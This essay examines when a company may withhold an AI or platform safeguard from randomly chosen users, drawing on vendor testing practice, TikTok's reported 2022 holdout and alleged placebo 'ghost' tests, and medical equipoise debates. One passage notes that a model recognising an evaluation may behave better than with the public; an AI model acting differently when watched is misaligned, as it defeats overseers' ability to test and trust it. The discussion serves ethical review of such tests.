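# When a company may test an AI model on users without an existing safeguard: uncertainty, consent, monitoring and the power to stop

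## What an unprotected holdout is and why a company would run one

An unprotected holdout is a test in which a company deliberately leaves some users without a safeguard that other users have, to measure what the safeguard does. A safeguard is anything that prevents or reduces harm from an AI model in public use, such as a filter that blocks dangerous replies, a monitor that flags conversations for human review, or a limit on what a recommendation system will show. The users without the safeguard are the holdout group, and the rest are the protected group. The sponsor is the organisation that runs and pays for the test, usually the company that operates the model.

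Holdouts come from ordinary product testing, where little is at stake if 1% of customers keep the old checkout page for a few months. Doctors and regulators have argued for decades about when a medical trial may withhold a treatment from some patients, and most of the ethical questions about unprotected holdouts come from that debate.

### How random assignment works

Suppose a chat service has 10 million monthly users. Before a reply reaches the screen, a program called an output filter reads it and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The company wants to know whether the filter is still needed, so it switches it off for 1% of users, which is 100,000 people, and changes nothing else. To pick them, software runs each account's identifier through a fixed scrambling formula that yields an effectively random number, and the accounts whose numbers fall in the lowest 1% lose the filter. The formula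 gives an account the same number every time, so the same people stay in the group.

Users have to be assigned to the holdout at random because every other method mixes the filter's effect with something else. If users could switch the filter off themselves, the holdout group would fill up with people who wanted what it blocks. Comparing the month before with the month after would pick up everything else that changed in between, which is why *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) rules out naive before-and-after comparisons as a test of cause. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to record, so any difference larger than chance would produce is caused by the filter.

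Suppose (the figures are invented) that 300 people in the holdout group receive a dangerous reply during the month, against 100 people in an equally large sample of the protected group. The difference is 200 per 100,000, give or take about 40 for chance. Across the whole service, that means the filter protects roughly 20,000 people a month from a dangerous reply. The best estimate is also that 200 people in the holdout group received a dangerous reply because of the test. In general, if the rate of harm is *p*₁ without the safeguard and *p*₀ with it, a holdout group of *n* people yields an estimate of *p*₁ − *p*₀ and adds about *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) cases of harm, so the test hurts more people the better the safeguard works. Withholding a safeguard is harmless only if the safeguard is useless, which is why it matters so much whether anyone knowledgeable really doubts that it works (medical ethicists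 call such doubt equipoise).

### Ordinary product holdouts

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users usually each run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Most last between three days and three months and test a single change.

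A product holdout runs longer and usually covers many changes at once. The company keeps a small group on the old version while it releases new features to everyone else, then compares the two groups after some months. *Holdouts*, documentation from the testing-software company Statsig, recommends holding out 1% to 2% of users for three to six months. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* and Optimizely's *Local holdouts* both give a range of 1% to 5%, and Optimizely's software shows a warning above 5%. According to GrowthBook, another vendor, product teams at Facebook and X withheld all their new features from 5% or less of traffic for six months, then released that group and drew a new one.

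None of these numbers is based on a judgement about harm. Statsig favours a small group so that fewer people miss out on new features, and an end within six months because old code is a burden to maintain. A sponsor who defends an unprotected holdout by saying it involved "only 1%" is relying on a convention that vendors adopted for other purposes.

Spotify warns that leaving holdout users without a critical safety feature "may not be acceptable", and says most organisations exempt bug fixes, compliance requirements and infrastructure changes. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* (2022) advises against withholding bug fixes, since that knowingly gives people a broken product. These are cautions rather than rules, and the software can work against them. In what Statsig calls a global holdout, the system automatically withholds every new feature of the relevant type from the holdout group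 unless the team opts that feature out. If engineers release a new safeguard behind an ordinary feature switch, the holdout group will go without it until somebody makes an exception, even if nobody decided to leave those users unprotected.

### Delaying, removing and faking a safeguard

A company can create an unprotected holdout by delaying a new safeguard for some users. Everyone else gets the safeguard, while the holdout group keeps the product as it was. Instagram made this kind of comparison in 2020. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which collects evidence from platforms and leaked documents, reports that Instagram found recent product changes had reduced how severe people said the bullying was but not how common it was, so a simple count of bullied users would have missed the improvement.

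Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also delays enforcement on selected posts instead of for selected users. It leaves a small share of rule-breaking content up for as long as seven days before acting on it, and compares the results with those for content it acted on immediately. It never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation imagery, which is a tighter limit than any in the product guides. Because anyone may come across a held-out post, there is no fixed holdout group whose members Meta could ask for consent.

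Vendors call it a backtest when a company removes an existing feature, such as a safeguard, from a small set of users to see what changes. Statsig generally advises against this because people already use the feature, but allows for it when the measurement is critical. In its 2022 guide, Statsig adds that backtests work best on changes users cannot see. For safeguards, invisible changes are a worse choice, because a person who cannot tell that an output filter is gone has no reason to take more care, complain or leave. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok ran a test of this kind when it switched off a safeguard for 10% of its US users.

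Removing an old safeguard probably differs from delaying a new one more in what the company already believes than in what users lose. The company may have little evidence about a new safeguard, but it chose to give the old one to everybody, presumably for a reason. Removal looks worse than delay because it takes away something that people had and may have relied on, but someone who opens an account today and is placed in a backtest never had the safeguard. A "delay" that lasts two years is also hard to distinguish from a decision to leave people without it.

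An unprotected holdout can give users a control that does nothing. Mozilla, a non-profit foundation, recruited more than 20,000 volunteers to install a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube, and randomly assigned them to six groups. In four groups the button sent YouTube one of its standard feedback messages, in one there was no button, and in the last the button had no effect. Mozilla needed the inactive button because pressing it still recorded which videos a person didn't want, which let Mozilla see what YouTube would have recommended without the complaint. The volunteers had opted into the research, and Mozilla described the inactive button publicly.

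Without those two conditions, the test becomes a deception. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) describe how the dating site OkCupid, around 2014, showed people high compatibility scores whatever their true scores were. They consider fake controls on social media "rarely ethical", but allow exceptions, such as a platform that ignores requests for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder. In their own experiment, with 762 participants, a slider that did not do what it claimed raised satisfaction with a Twitter feed only slightly, which weakens the argument that a fake control at least makes people happier. Fake safeguards carry a further danger, because a parent who turns on a "teen mode" that does nothing will probably supervise less than a parent who was never offered one.

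### Reasons for running one

A safeguard that checks every reply with a second model uses computing power and makes the user wait. Filters also block harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about what dose of a drug is dangerous. A filter built for last year's model may add little to a newer one that refuses dangerous requests on its own, and several safeguards may all be catching the same replies. Product teams know this problem well. GrowthBook cites an Airbnb finding that the summed effects of separate experiments were twice the joint effect measured with a holdout. Filters may not behave the same way, but a company that has tested them only one at a time can't rule out a similar overestimate.

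Some effects also take a long time to appear. Facebook assigned a random group of users to what it called a "minimal integrity holdout", in which the formula that ranks posts contained fewer terms for content quality. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. Sigerson and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a holdout group. Such reversals are generally rare in platform experiments, but changes to content quality are among the few cases where the workshop's participants expected them. A short test can therefore suggest that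 a safeguard hurts the business when it helps over a longer period. However, activity and watch time are commercial outcomes, and neither result shows whether anyone in the holdout group came to harm.

The most interesting reason to run an unprotected holdout is that the model's good behaviour may depend on the safeguard, which data from protected users cannot reveal. The company's logs record which replies the filter blocked, but not what would have happened next if those replies had gone through. Users learn what the filter stops and may give up asking. The model also produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, including any refusal the filter inserted, so an unfiltered conversation can take a different course within a few turns. Laboratory tests can run the model with the filter off, but they can replace observation of real use only if the model behaves the same way in both,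 and a model that recognises an evaluation may behave better there than it would with the public. This is a good argument for observing the model without its safeguard, but it doesn't show that the company has to do so with ordinary users who know nothing about it.

A holdout can also fail to answer the question that justified it. According to *SQR* (2018), a paper on how to run online experiments, most long-term holdouts continue until someone ends them, "without any learning", and a company should start one only with a clear objective. Broad questions are harder to answer than narrow ones, such as whether teenagers get fewer unwanted messages from strangers. Changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, and a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people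 found no difference in general well-being between users with new ranking changes and a six-month holdout group. Little or no average change is also weak reassurance, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

### Terms from research ethics

An *ethics committee* reviews a study before it starts, can require changes or refuse approval, and can suspend the study later. In the United States it is called an institutional review board. These boards were created in response to abuses like the Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis to follow the disease. Polonioli and colleagues observe that company tests of this kind sometimes go through internal review but rarely through ethics review.

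A *monitoring board* is an independent group that sees the results from each arm of a test as they accumulate and advises the sponsor whether to continue. In medical trials it is called a data monitoring committee. Unlike an ethics committee, which mostly judges the plan, a monitoring board judges what is happening to the people in the test.

A study poses *minimal risk* if its risk is no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations. The US definition, in the Justice Department's version on FindLaw, covers both the probability and the magnitude of harm, so the risk of a terrible harm is not minimal just because the harm is unlikely. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), certain kinds of minimal-risk research qualify for a faster review.

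### The questions a reviewer must answer

Anyone asked to approve or judge an unprotected holdout has six questions to answer in order, because a bad answer to an early one is usually enough to reject the test. For example, if everyone competent already knows that the safeguard prevents serious harm, the test is unacceptable even with a small holdout group and a diligent monitoring board.

1. Is there real uncertainty about whether people are better off with the safeguard?
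2. Is it necessary to expose users, or would some other evidence answer the question?
3. How much harm is tolerable, both to users and to bystanders, the people who don't use the model but whom it can still hurt?
4. Who has agreed to take part, and what did they know when they agreed?
5. Who is watching the results while the test runs?
6. Who can stop it, and can they do so if the sponsor objects?

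## What happened when TikTok withheld a safety feature from 10% of its US users

The best documented unprotected holdout is one that TikTok ran in 2022, but most of what the public knows about it comes from a single document, a 14-page review of one teenager's account that TikTok staff wrote in March 2023. TikTok later handed over the review in litigation, and a court sealed it. Olivia Carville, a reporter at Bloomberg, obtained it and published an article about it on 4 August 2026. Two US senators then wrote to TikTok because of her article. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the test to an existing lawsuit, and Carville and Mekelburg, in *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features on teens*, report that James attributed the new claims to the same article. Because these accounts share a source, their agreement is weak confirmation. TikTok has called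 the test routine, which at least confirms that it ran one.

### How TikTok set up the test

TikTok chooses videos for each person partly based on what they have watched, so someone who lingers on sad videos can end up seeing little else. In late 2021 the company developed changes to its recommendation system, which staff called "filter bubble prevention strategies", to break up runs of videos about subjects such as loneliness, self-harm or extreme dieting. The aim was to limit repetition rather than delete videos, many of which TikTok's rules allow.

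According to Bloomberg's account of the sealed review, TikTok gave the safeguard to about 90% of its US users and withheld it from the rest, about 15 million people at the time. Software picked the holdout accounts at random, and some belonged to minors. The test ran for up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, a summary of Carville's article. Carville and Mekelburg say the test began in 2021, while Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* puts the start in early 2022.

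It is also unclear whether the people in the holdout group lost the safeguard or never had it. Carville writes that TikTok switched it off for them, and TikTok's staff called the test a backtest, which usually implies removal. The Next Web describes a group that TikTok kept on the old version while everyone else moved to the new one. Both descriptions could be true if TikTok added some users to the group after they had received the safeguard and others before.

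TikTok reportedly withheld the safeguard for a commercial reason, to find out whether people would use the app less with it on. In the review, staff described leaving some users without it as "a delicate balance" between keeping people safe and measuring how the safeguard changed the number who opened the app each day.

### One user's account and the internal review

On 25 January 2022 the software placed the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York, in the holdout group. He died by suicide on 18 February.

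TikTok's staff reviewed his account about a year later, and The Next Web reports that they did so only because Businessweek had asked the company about teen safety. They examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in the last two weeks of his life, about 540 a day. Of these, 73% had themes like sadness or personal struggles but did not break TikTok's rules. Nearly 10% did break the rules, mainly those on suicide and self-harm. The reviewers called this an "onslaught" and attributed it to the test: "TikTok's filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect on this user by design."

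None of this establishes that the test caused his death. The reviewers looked at one account, and nobody can say what his feed would have contained with the safeguard on. TikTok hasn't published any figure for how much the safeguard reduced such runs on average. TikTok's moderators should also have removed the rule-breaking videos for everybody, in the holdout group or out of it. The safeguard might have spread those videos out, but it wasn't meant to remove them. Still, if Carville's account of the review is accurate, a 16-year-old in the holdout group received the kind of feed that TikTok had built the safeguard to prevent, and TikTok's own staff connected that feed to his being in the group.

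The reviewers recommended that TikTok shrink the holdout group to under 1% of users and end such tests after seven days. They added that a 1% group would still leave "at least 1.8 million US users" without the safeguard. That figure implies at least 180 million US users, whereas the estimate of 15 million in a 10% group implies 150 million. TikTok may have grown between the test and the review, or the two figures may rest on different ways of counting users.

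Neither recommendation dealt with minors or with telling anyone about the test. The reviewers seem to have thought the practice was acceptable if TikTok did much less of it.

### The placebo tests of Algo Refresh

New York also accuses TikTok of giving people a safeguard that did nothing. These claims come from an amended complaint that James filed on 31 August 2026 and that a court unsealed on 7 October. No court has ruled on whether they are true.

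In March 2023 TikTok introduced Algo Refresh, a control that lets users reset their recommendations when their feed fills up with things they don't want to see. New York alleges that in three tests that year, TikTok gave randomly selected users a version that appeared to work but left their recommendations unchanged. TikTok staff called these "ghost" experiments. The first test, before the launch, gave this version to more than 19,000 users, and later tests gave it to more than 28,000 in April and more than 16,000 in May. The total is over 63,000, but the same person could be counted more than once. According to the complaint, these users included children and teenagers. TikTok allegedly compared them with people who had the working control, to see how a real reset affected time on the app and advertising revenue.

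Before the test, a product manager responsible for digital well-being objected that it could mislead users. The manager wrote that the point of the feature was to give people control, and "a placebo group completely conflicts with that." A colleague replied that leaving a feature visible but disabling it was a common way to test products.

The colleague had a point about the method, because a placebo separates the effect of changing the feed from the effect of pressing a button, which an ordinary holdout cannot do. But New York alleges that TikTok's users did not know they were in a test, whereas the people who pressed Mozilla's inactive button on YouTube had volunteered.

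These groups were much smaller than the 2022 holdout. Even the largest was far below the 1% that the internal review recommended in March 2023, so following that advice would not have prevented them. The people in them had asked for help with their feeds, so they were more likely than the average user to have been seeing content that upset them.

How much protection the placebo group lost depends on how well the real reset worked. New York alleges that it lasted for only 200 videos, after which TikTok went back to using the person's viewing history. Someone watching 540 videos a day would see 200 in less than a day. If the allegation is right, the placebo group lost little protection, but TikTok was also overstating what the working version did. According to The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*, a company spokesperson said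 New York had mischaracterised how the feature works.

### TikTok's replies

TikTok told Bloomberg that the 2022 test was routine and that it has since refined its testing. It expressed sympathy for bereaved families and said it invests heavily in detecting and removing harmful videos. After New York's allegations became public, the company said that "like most companies" it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world.

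Carville and Mekelburg report that TikTok, in a court filing, acknowledged tests in which some of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that these tests make the platform less safe for those users. James claims instead that TikTok gave the holdout group an experience that was "less safe by design".

The dispute is partly about what to compare the holdout group with. If the safeguard worked, people without it were less safe than people with it, and James is right. But if the holdout group kept the feed they already had, TikTok can argue that the test left them no worse off than before. That defence works only if TikTok delayed the safeguard for them rather than switching it off. It also does little for the company's reputation, since TikTok had a safer version ready and chose not to give it to them. TikTok could instead claim that it did not know whether the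 safeguard made anyone safer, but it has not argued this in any of its published replies.

TikTok had earlier opportunities to disclose the test. Two weeks after the internal review, its chief executive, Shou Chew, told Congress that safety was a core priority, "in particular for teens". When Representative Gus Bilirakis asked him about Chase Nasca at that hearing, Chew answered that TikTok took such issues very seriously and offered mental health resources to people who searched for suicide content. In written answers to Congress that May, the company said it did not believe that using TikTok had caused any user's suicide. The Next Web reports that these answers did not mention the test. It isn't publicly known whether Chew had heard of the test or read the review when he testified.

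### The senators' questions and the lawsuits

On 19 August 2026 Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), a Republican and a Democrat who sponsor a child safety bill together, sent TikTok 13 questions with a deadline of 1 September. They asked for each experiment's dates, purpose and selection criteria, the number of minors in each group by age, every metric TikTok used, the results, and the unredacted review. They also asked who had approved the test, whether anyone had assessed the risks first, what evidence of harm TikTok already had, and why it let minors into the holdout group.

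Some of the senators' questions go well beyond this test. They asked TikTok to list every US experiment since January 2019 in which it had withheld, delayed or weakened a protection, and to count the people in such experiments since January 2021. They also asked whether it had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because of the effect on engagement, and whether it still runs tests of this kind on minors. The rest are about what the company and its executives knew, including whether it was already planning a holdout when it testified to the Senate on 26 October 2021. A company that had submitted its plan to an ethics committee would already have had most of these answers on file.

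TikTok did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the letter, and did not immediately respond when The Record sought comment for *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*. On 2 September, the day after the deadline, Blumenthal was still demanding answers, according to WSHU's *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (2026). Reports on the New York complaint in October mention no reply, although TikTok may have answered privately.

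Nasca's parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023. A judge dismissed their case in 2025 under Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from many claims over what users post. Their appeal was pending in August 2026.

New York's case has gone further. The state sued in October 2024 under its consumer protection laws, alleging among other things that TikTok had misrepresented how safe it was for children (New York Supreme Court, *People v. TikTok Inc*, 2026). In May 2025 a judge struck some allegations about children's privacy and the company's relationship with the Chinese government but refused to dismiss the counts (Mealey's, *Justice Denies TikTok Motion To Dismiss In New York Suit*, 2025).

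TikTok settled a similar lawsuit with Alabama in September 2026. Carville and Mekelburg put the settlement at up to $300 million, while NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (2026) gives $100 million. TikTok has settled several other cases before trial, and NPR reported on 20 October that no jury had heard a case against the company. So nobody has been cross-examined about the holdout or the placebo tests before a jury.

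### The decisions the case exposes

TikTok could have used the same holdout to test whether the safeguard protected people, by comparing how often the two randomly assigned groups saw long runs of distressing videos. This would not have required withholding the safeguard from any more users. TikTok may have done so, but the only measures described in public are commercial. In Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a commentator argues that releasing the change to 90% of users suggests TikTok already suspected it was an improvement. That seems likely, though a company can think a feature is good enough to release without evidence that it prevents harm.

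The holdout group was twice the usual upper limit of 5% for commercial tests. A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team, who worked there during the test, told Bloomberg that such tests are common but this one was flawed, partly because the group was too big. TikTok did not address his criticisms directly and hasn't explained why it needed 10%.

A year is also about twice as long as most vendors recommend. The seven-day test that the reviewers proposed would greatly reduce exposure, but it would miss slow changes in behaviour like those that Facebook and YouTube observed over months. A sponsor that wants to study long-term use would have to justify the longer exposure or give up studying it.

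The senators wrote that TikTok "presumably intentionally" included minors. Perhaps equally likely, nobody thought to exclude them, since a random sample of all US accounts includes teenagers by default. The former team leader said TikTok should have left out both minors and content such as suicide videos. Leaving the most dangerous content out of the test would have kept part of the safeguard on for everybody while the company tested the rest. Excluding minors is harder when a company doesn't know which users are minors. NPR, citing court records, reports that TikTok avoided surveying users' ages because it feared having to give the results to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. TikTok says NPR's citations are "cherry-picked".

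TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when watched repeatedly. According to the senators, it did not mention that millions of people would go without the protection. A parent who read the announcement could reasonably have worried less, expecting their child's account to get the protection soon.

Public accounts of the test do not identify anyone whose job was to watch for harm in the holdout group while it ran. The former team leader said he had not known about the test, though in a company of TikTok's size that proves little. The timing of the review is stronger evidence that no one was watching, because staff connected Nasca's feed to the test about a year after he died, when a journalist's questions prompted them to look. If TikTok had checked which test group a user was in whenever it learned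 of that user's death, it might have found the connection while millions of others were still in the holdout group. It is less clear who could have acted on it. In 2023, according to New York, the product manager spotted the problem with the placebo tests before they began, and TikTok ran them anyway.

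## Deciding whether there is enough uncertainty to justify the test

The best defence for testing a model on some users without a safeguard is that nobody knew whether the safeguard made people safer. This is hard to check, because any company can say it was unsure. Medical ethicists have argued since the 1970s about whose uncertainty counts, what they must be uncertain about, and what that uncertainty permits.

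Schwab (2004), in *Determining Research through Underdetermined Treatment*, describes two medical treatments as being in equipoise when the evidence gives a medical expert no responsible way to favour either. Worries about equipoise were central to the objections that halted a hepatitis B vaccine trial the US health department had planned in Guinea-Bissau, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*.

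### Fried's requirement

Charles Fried, a law professor, brought the term "equipoise" into research ethics in 1974. *Equipoise* (London, 2020) reconstructs his reasoning. In this account, a doctor owes each patient "unqualified fidelity" and must choose the treatment that seems likely to do that patient the most good. If two drugs each help 75% of patients but one helps more when it works, the doctor has to prescribe that one. Random assignment leaves the choice to chance, so a doctor can agree to it only if both treatments look equally good for this patient after weighing every benefit and harm by its probability.

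Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objected that the slightest evidence upsets this balance. Researchers usually favour a new treatment before the trial begins, for the same reasons they thought it worth testing. During the trial, each pair of patients adds equally to the final result, so a doctor who would feel uneasy about enrolling someone just before the result becomes statistically significant should feel uneasy after the first pair. Freedman cites a trial of breast cancer treatments that collapsed for lack of patients, largely because the doctors responsible for recruiting them already preferred one treatment.

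London adds that Fried's rule allows worthless studies. Under this rule, a doctor with excellent evidence that two treatments are equally good may randomise patients between them, although the trial can only confirm what everyone already knows.

Applied to safeguards, Fried's rule would forbid almost every test, since the engineers who built a filter presumably expect it to do more good than harm. The rule is also easy to abuse, because if only the testers' beliefs matter, a company can qualify by not examining its own data. Freedman answers this well by comparing researchers who agree to stay ignorant of interim results to a doctor who never calls the laboratory for a patient's test results. A company with two years of unexamined logs on what its filter blocks is in the same position, and its ignorance shouldn't count as uncertainty.

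### Clinical equipoise

Freedman kept the duty to patients but changed whose uncertainty matters. In what he called clinical equipoise, competent experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will once they hear of a promising new one. An individual researcher may strongly prefer one treatment, provided she recognises that colleagues she considers responsible prefer the other. The argument runs as follows:

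1. Doctors who run a trial owe the participants a duty of care, so they may not give anyone a treatment they know to be inferior.
2. They know a treatment to be inferior only if the evidence would convince the expert community. A hunch is not enough, however strong.
3. Informed experts disagree about which of the two treatments is better.
4. Nobody therefore knows either treatment to be inferior, and every participant will get one that some competent expert would have chosen.
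5. Random assignment is therefore compatible with the duty of care.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Freedman defends it on the grounds that medicine is a collective enterprise. Doctors earn their licences by learning what the profession has established, and courts judge malpractice by what other doctors do. London adds that banning the trial would not protect anyone, because patients would still receive one treatment or the other depending on where they live or who is on call.

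London's point is weaker for safeguards. Without the test, every user of the service would have the filter, so the test causes all of the exposure. If several comparable services run without such a filter, that is some evidence that competent people disagree about its value, though those services may only be saving money.

Freedman sets two conditions for an ethical trial. It must begin in clinical equipoise, and it must be designed so that a successful result can reasonably be expected to end the disagreement among experts. A trial too small or artificial to change anyone's mind fails the second condition, even if the experts are evenly split. Equipoise ends once "no open-minded clinician informed of the results would still favor" the losing treatment, which may happen well before the planned finish. Freedman also rules out trials of quack remedies such as laetrile, a discredited cancer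 treatment, because they have no support among experts. For the same reason, a petition from users who hate a filter doesn't create clinical equipoise, although their complaints are evidence of the problems the filter causes them.

### Objections and replies

In *A critique of clinical equipoise*, Miller and Brody reject premise 1. They think research and treatment are different activities with different ethics, and that it is a mistake to apply a doctor's duties to research. Their later article, *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007), points out that no good doctor would choose a patient's drug by tossing a coin and then avoid finding out which drug it was, yet a blinded randomised trial requires both. Trials also include procedures, such as lumbar punctures, that carry some risk and do the patient no good. If researchers owed participants the same duty that doctors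 owe patients, those procedures would be wrong too.

They also separate two principles that Freedman's followers tend to merge. The "honest null hypothesis" principle is that researchers shouldn't already know the answer to the trial's question. The "no inferior treatment" principle is that nobody should be assigned something worse than the established treatment. A trial comparing a new antidepressant with a placebo can satisfy the first and violate the second, because researchers may not know whether the new drug beats a placebo but know that older drugs do.

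Miller and Brody would replace equipoise with a requirement not to exploit participants. A risk that brings a participant no benefit must not be excessive, however valuable the knowledge gained, and the value of that knowledge must justify even a small risk.

Paul Miller and Charles Weijer, two prominent defenders of clinical equipoise, object in *Equipoise and the Duty of Care in Clinical Research* (2007) that the alternative to it never specifies which risks are excessive. Its supporters define excessive risks as those above an "acceptable" threshold, which is circular, and otherwise tell ethics committees to use their judgement. Clinical equipoise at least gives a committee a question whose answer outsiders can check. If the question is only whether a risk is acceptable, a sponsor that wants to run its test can nearly always answer yes.

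If a doctor is convinced that one treatment is better for her patient, her colleagues' disagreement doesn't obviously release her from the duty of care to act on her own judgement. In London's account, Weijer and Miller respond by adding a check on individual doctors. A doctor may offer a patient a place in an approved trial unless she believes it would be medically irresponsible and has evidence that ought to convince her colleagues. London objects that this check is either weaker than the duty it was meant to honour or as demanding as Fried's rule, with the same problems. The check is still useful to a company. If a safety engineer believes that a holdout will hurt people, the fact that experts disagree doesn't answer her concern until they have seen her evidence.

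Clinical equipoise can also end before a company has enough evidence to set a policy, because choosing for one person takes less evidence. Suppose interim results leave every expert 80% confident that a filter prevents harm. All of them would now want it switched on for their own children, so clinical equipoise has ended. But the company may reasonably want stronger evidence before it commits to running the filter for years, and if it continues the test to get that evidence, it can no longer claim that experts disagree. London's account partly answers this difficulty, since well-informed experts change their minds at different times and a minority may favour the losing arm for some time. This is more plausible for a large profession than for one company's staff, who share the same data and may all change their minds at about the same time.

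Some critics think only the participant's judgement matters, because people value outcomes differently and an informed adult may accept a worse option to help science. Chambers (2011), in *Confusions in the equipoise concept*, notes the argument that informed consent protects people well enough without equipoise. Freedman rejected an early version of it, arguing that a patient's willingness to accept inferior treatment doesn't make it right for a doctor to offer it. Even if the argument is sound, a sponsor can use it only if it asks people for their consent. A company that puts users in a holdout group without telling them therefore has to rely more on real uncertainty to justify the test.

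### Whether a company owes users a doctor's duty

A company might argue that Freedman's premise 1 doesn't apply to a chat service, because the service doesn't examine its users or promise to act in their best interests. This is partly right, since most users are not ill and many never ask for anything dangerous.

London argues that the duty applies to other researchers as well as doctors. Economists and psychologists also run randomised trials, and it would be odd if whether a study was acceptable depended on the profession of the person running it. He bases the duty on treating participants as the equals of everyone else, including the people who will benefit from the research. On that basis, a company cannot knowingly give some users worse protection against serious harm to serve the others better.

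London distinguishes basic interests from personal ones. Basic interests are the physical and mental capacities and social freedoms a person needs to form and pursue a plan of life, which serious injury or illness can destroy. Personal interests are the specific things a person wants. When basic interests are at risk, each participant must receive protection that at least "a reasonable minority of experts" would consider best for that person. When only personal interests are at risk, researchers may withhold something effective if participants agree, as in a placebo trial for baldness or mild allergies. A filter that blocks instructions for suicide protects basic interests, while one that removes swear words mostly protects personal ones.

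When extra risks to participants' basic interests bring them no benefit, London suggests basing the limits on comparable public service, such as the work of paramedics and volunteer firefighters. This gives a committee a firmer standard than "not excessive". But people in an undisclosed holdout group, unlike firefighters, don't know they are taking part and haven't volunteered.

Rejecting London's view wouldn't free the company from obligations to users either, because Miller and Brody drop the doctor's duty altogether but still forbid exploitation. A company also decides whether the filter is on, knows more about its effects than any user, and usually gives users no way to notice when it is off. Those facts support at least a modest duty not to expose people to serious, avoidable harm for the company's own purposes.

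### The Declaration of Helsinki

Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, whether participants may go without a treatment depends first on the evidence for it. According to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 2000 revision advocated placebo-controlled trials only when no proven intervention exists. The current text, from 2024, is less strict. Researchers should normally compare a new intervention with the best proven one. They may give participants something less, or nothing, if no proven intervention exists, or if the trial needs this for compelling scientific reasons and participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm from missing the proven intervention.

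Whether a sponsor may withhold a safeguard depends mostly on the exception. A sponsor could use it to withhold a filter against mild insults if no other design would answer the question, but not to withhold a filter that experts accept as preventing suicides, however good the scientific reasons. Filters that a company released after a few internal tests are harder to judge, because the Declaration doesn't specify how much evidence makes an intervention "proven".

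The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki was addressed mainly to doctors and only encouraged others to adopt its principles. In the 2024 version, the World Medical Association holds that all individuals, teams and organisations in medical research should uphold them (*DoH2013 vs DoH2024*). A company testing a mental health chatbot could be one of these organisations. Most tests that withhold a safeguard from some users are not medical research, but a reviewer can still use the rule as a standard.

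### Which experts count

Freedman's argument relies on members of a profession sharing their evidence. But the evidence about a company's filter is usually held inside the company, and the people who understand it are employees of the company sponsoring the test. Outside experts are more independent but may know only what the company has published.

This makes it easy to produce a disagreement that isn't real. If outsiders are unsure whether a filter works because the company won't show them its logs, they are simply uninformed, and reading the logs might settle the question without exposing anyone to risk. London's version of the test refers to fully informed experts. A sponsor that wants to rely on outside disagreement therefore has to let some outsiders see what its staff have seen, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

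Disagreement among staff is some evidence of uncertainty, but a reviewer should ask who is on each side. If everyone who works on safety wants to keep the filter and everyone who thinks it is useless has a growth target, the disagreement reflects a conflict of interest rather than equipoise. The relevant expertise also depends on the harm. Engineers can say how often a filter catches dangerous replies about self-harm, but a psychiatrist can better judge how those replies affect someone in crisis.

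No one has settled how many dissenters make a reasonable minority. One eccentric is too few, and requiring an even split would bring back Fried's problem. A workable rule might require several qualified people with no stake in the result to be willing to recommend going without the filter, in writing and with reasons.

### Uncertain about what

To justify withholding a filter from some users, a company must be uncertain about which group will be better off. Almost any test has an honest null hypothesis about something. A company may not know, for example, how the filter affects the time people spend on its service, but that uncertainty does not justify withholding it. Miller and Brody's distinction between the two principles is useful here even to someone who rejects their conclusion.

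Being unsure how well a filter works is not always enough to justify testing without it. Suppose that each month, per 100,000 users, a filter blocks 4,000 harmless requests and prevents *d* dangerous replies. Let *k* be the number of blocked harmless requests that would be as bad as one dangerous reply. The filter does more good than harm if *k* × *d* is greater than 4,000. If existing evidence puts *d* between 50 and 400, the filter is worth having throughout that range for anyone whose *k* is above 80, and not worth having for anyone whose *k* is below 10. A better estimate of *d* could help someone decide only if their *k* is between 10 and 80.

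When the dangerous replies are instructions for suicide, most people would put *k* in the thousands. Every plausible value of *d* then leads to the same decision, so not knowing how large the effect is doesn't justify a test. When the dangerous replies are bad tax advice, *k* might well be 30, and the same uncertainty about *d* leaves doubt about whether to keep the filter.

Two experts can also agree on every number and disagree only about *k*. This is a disagreement about values, which a holdout can't settle, so the test would fail Freedman's second condition.

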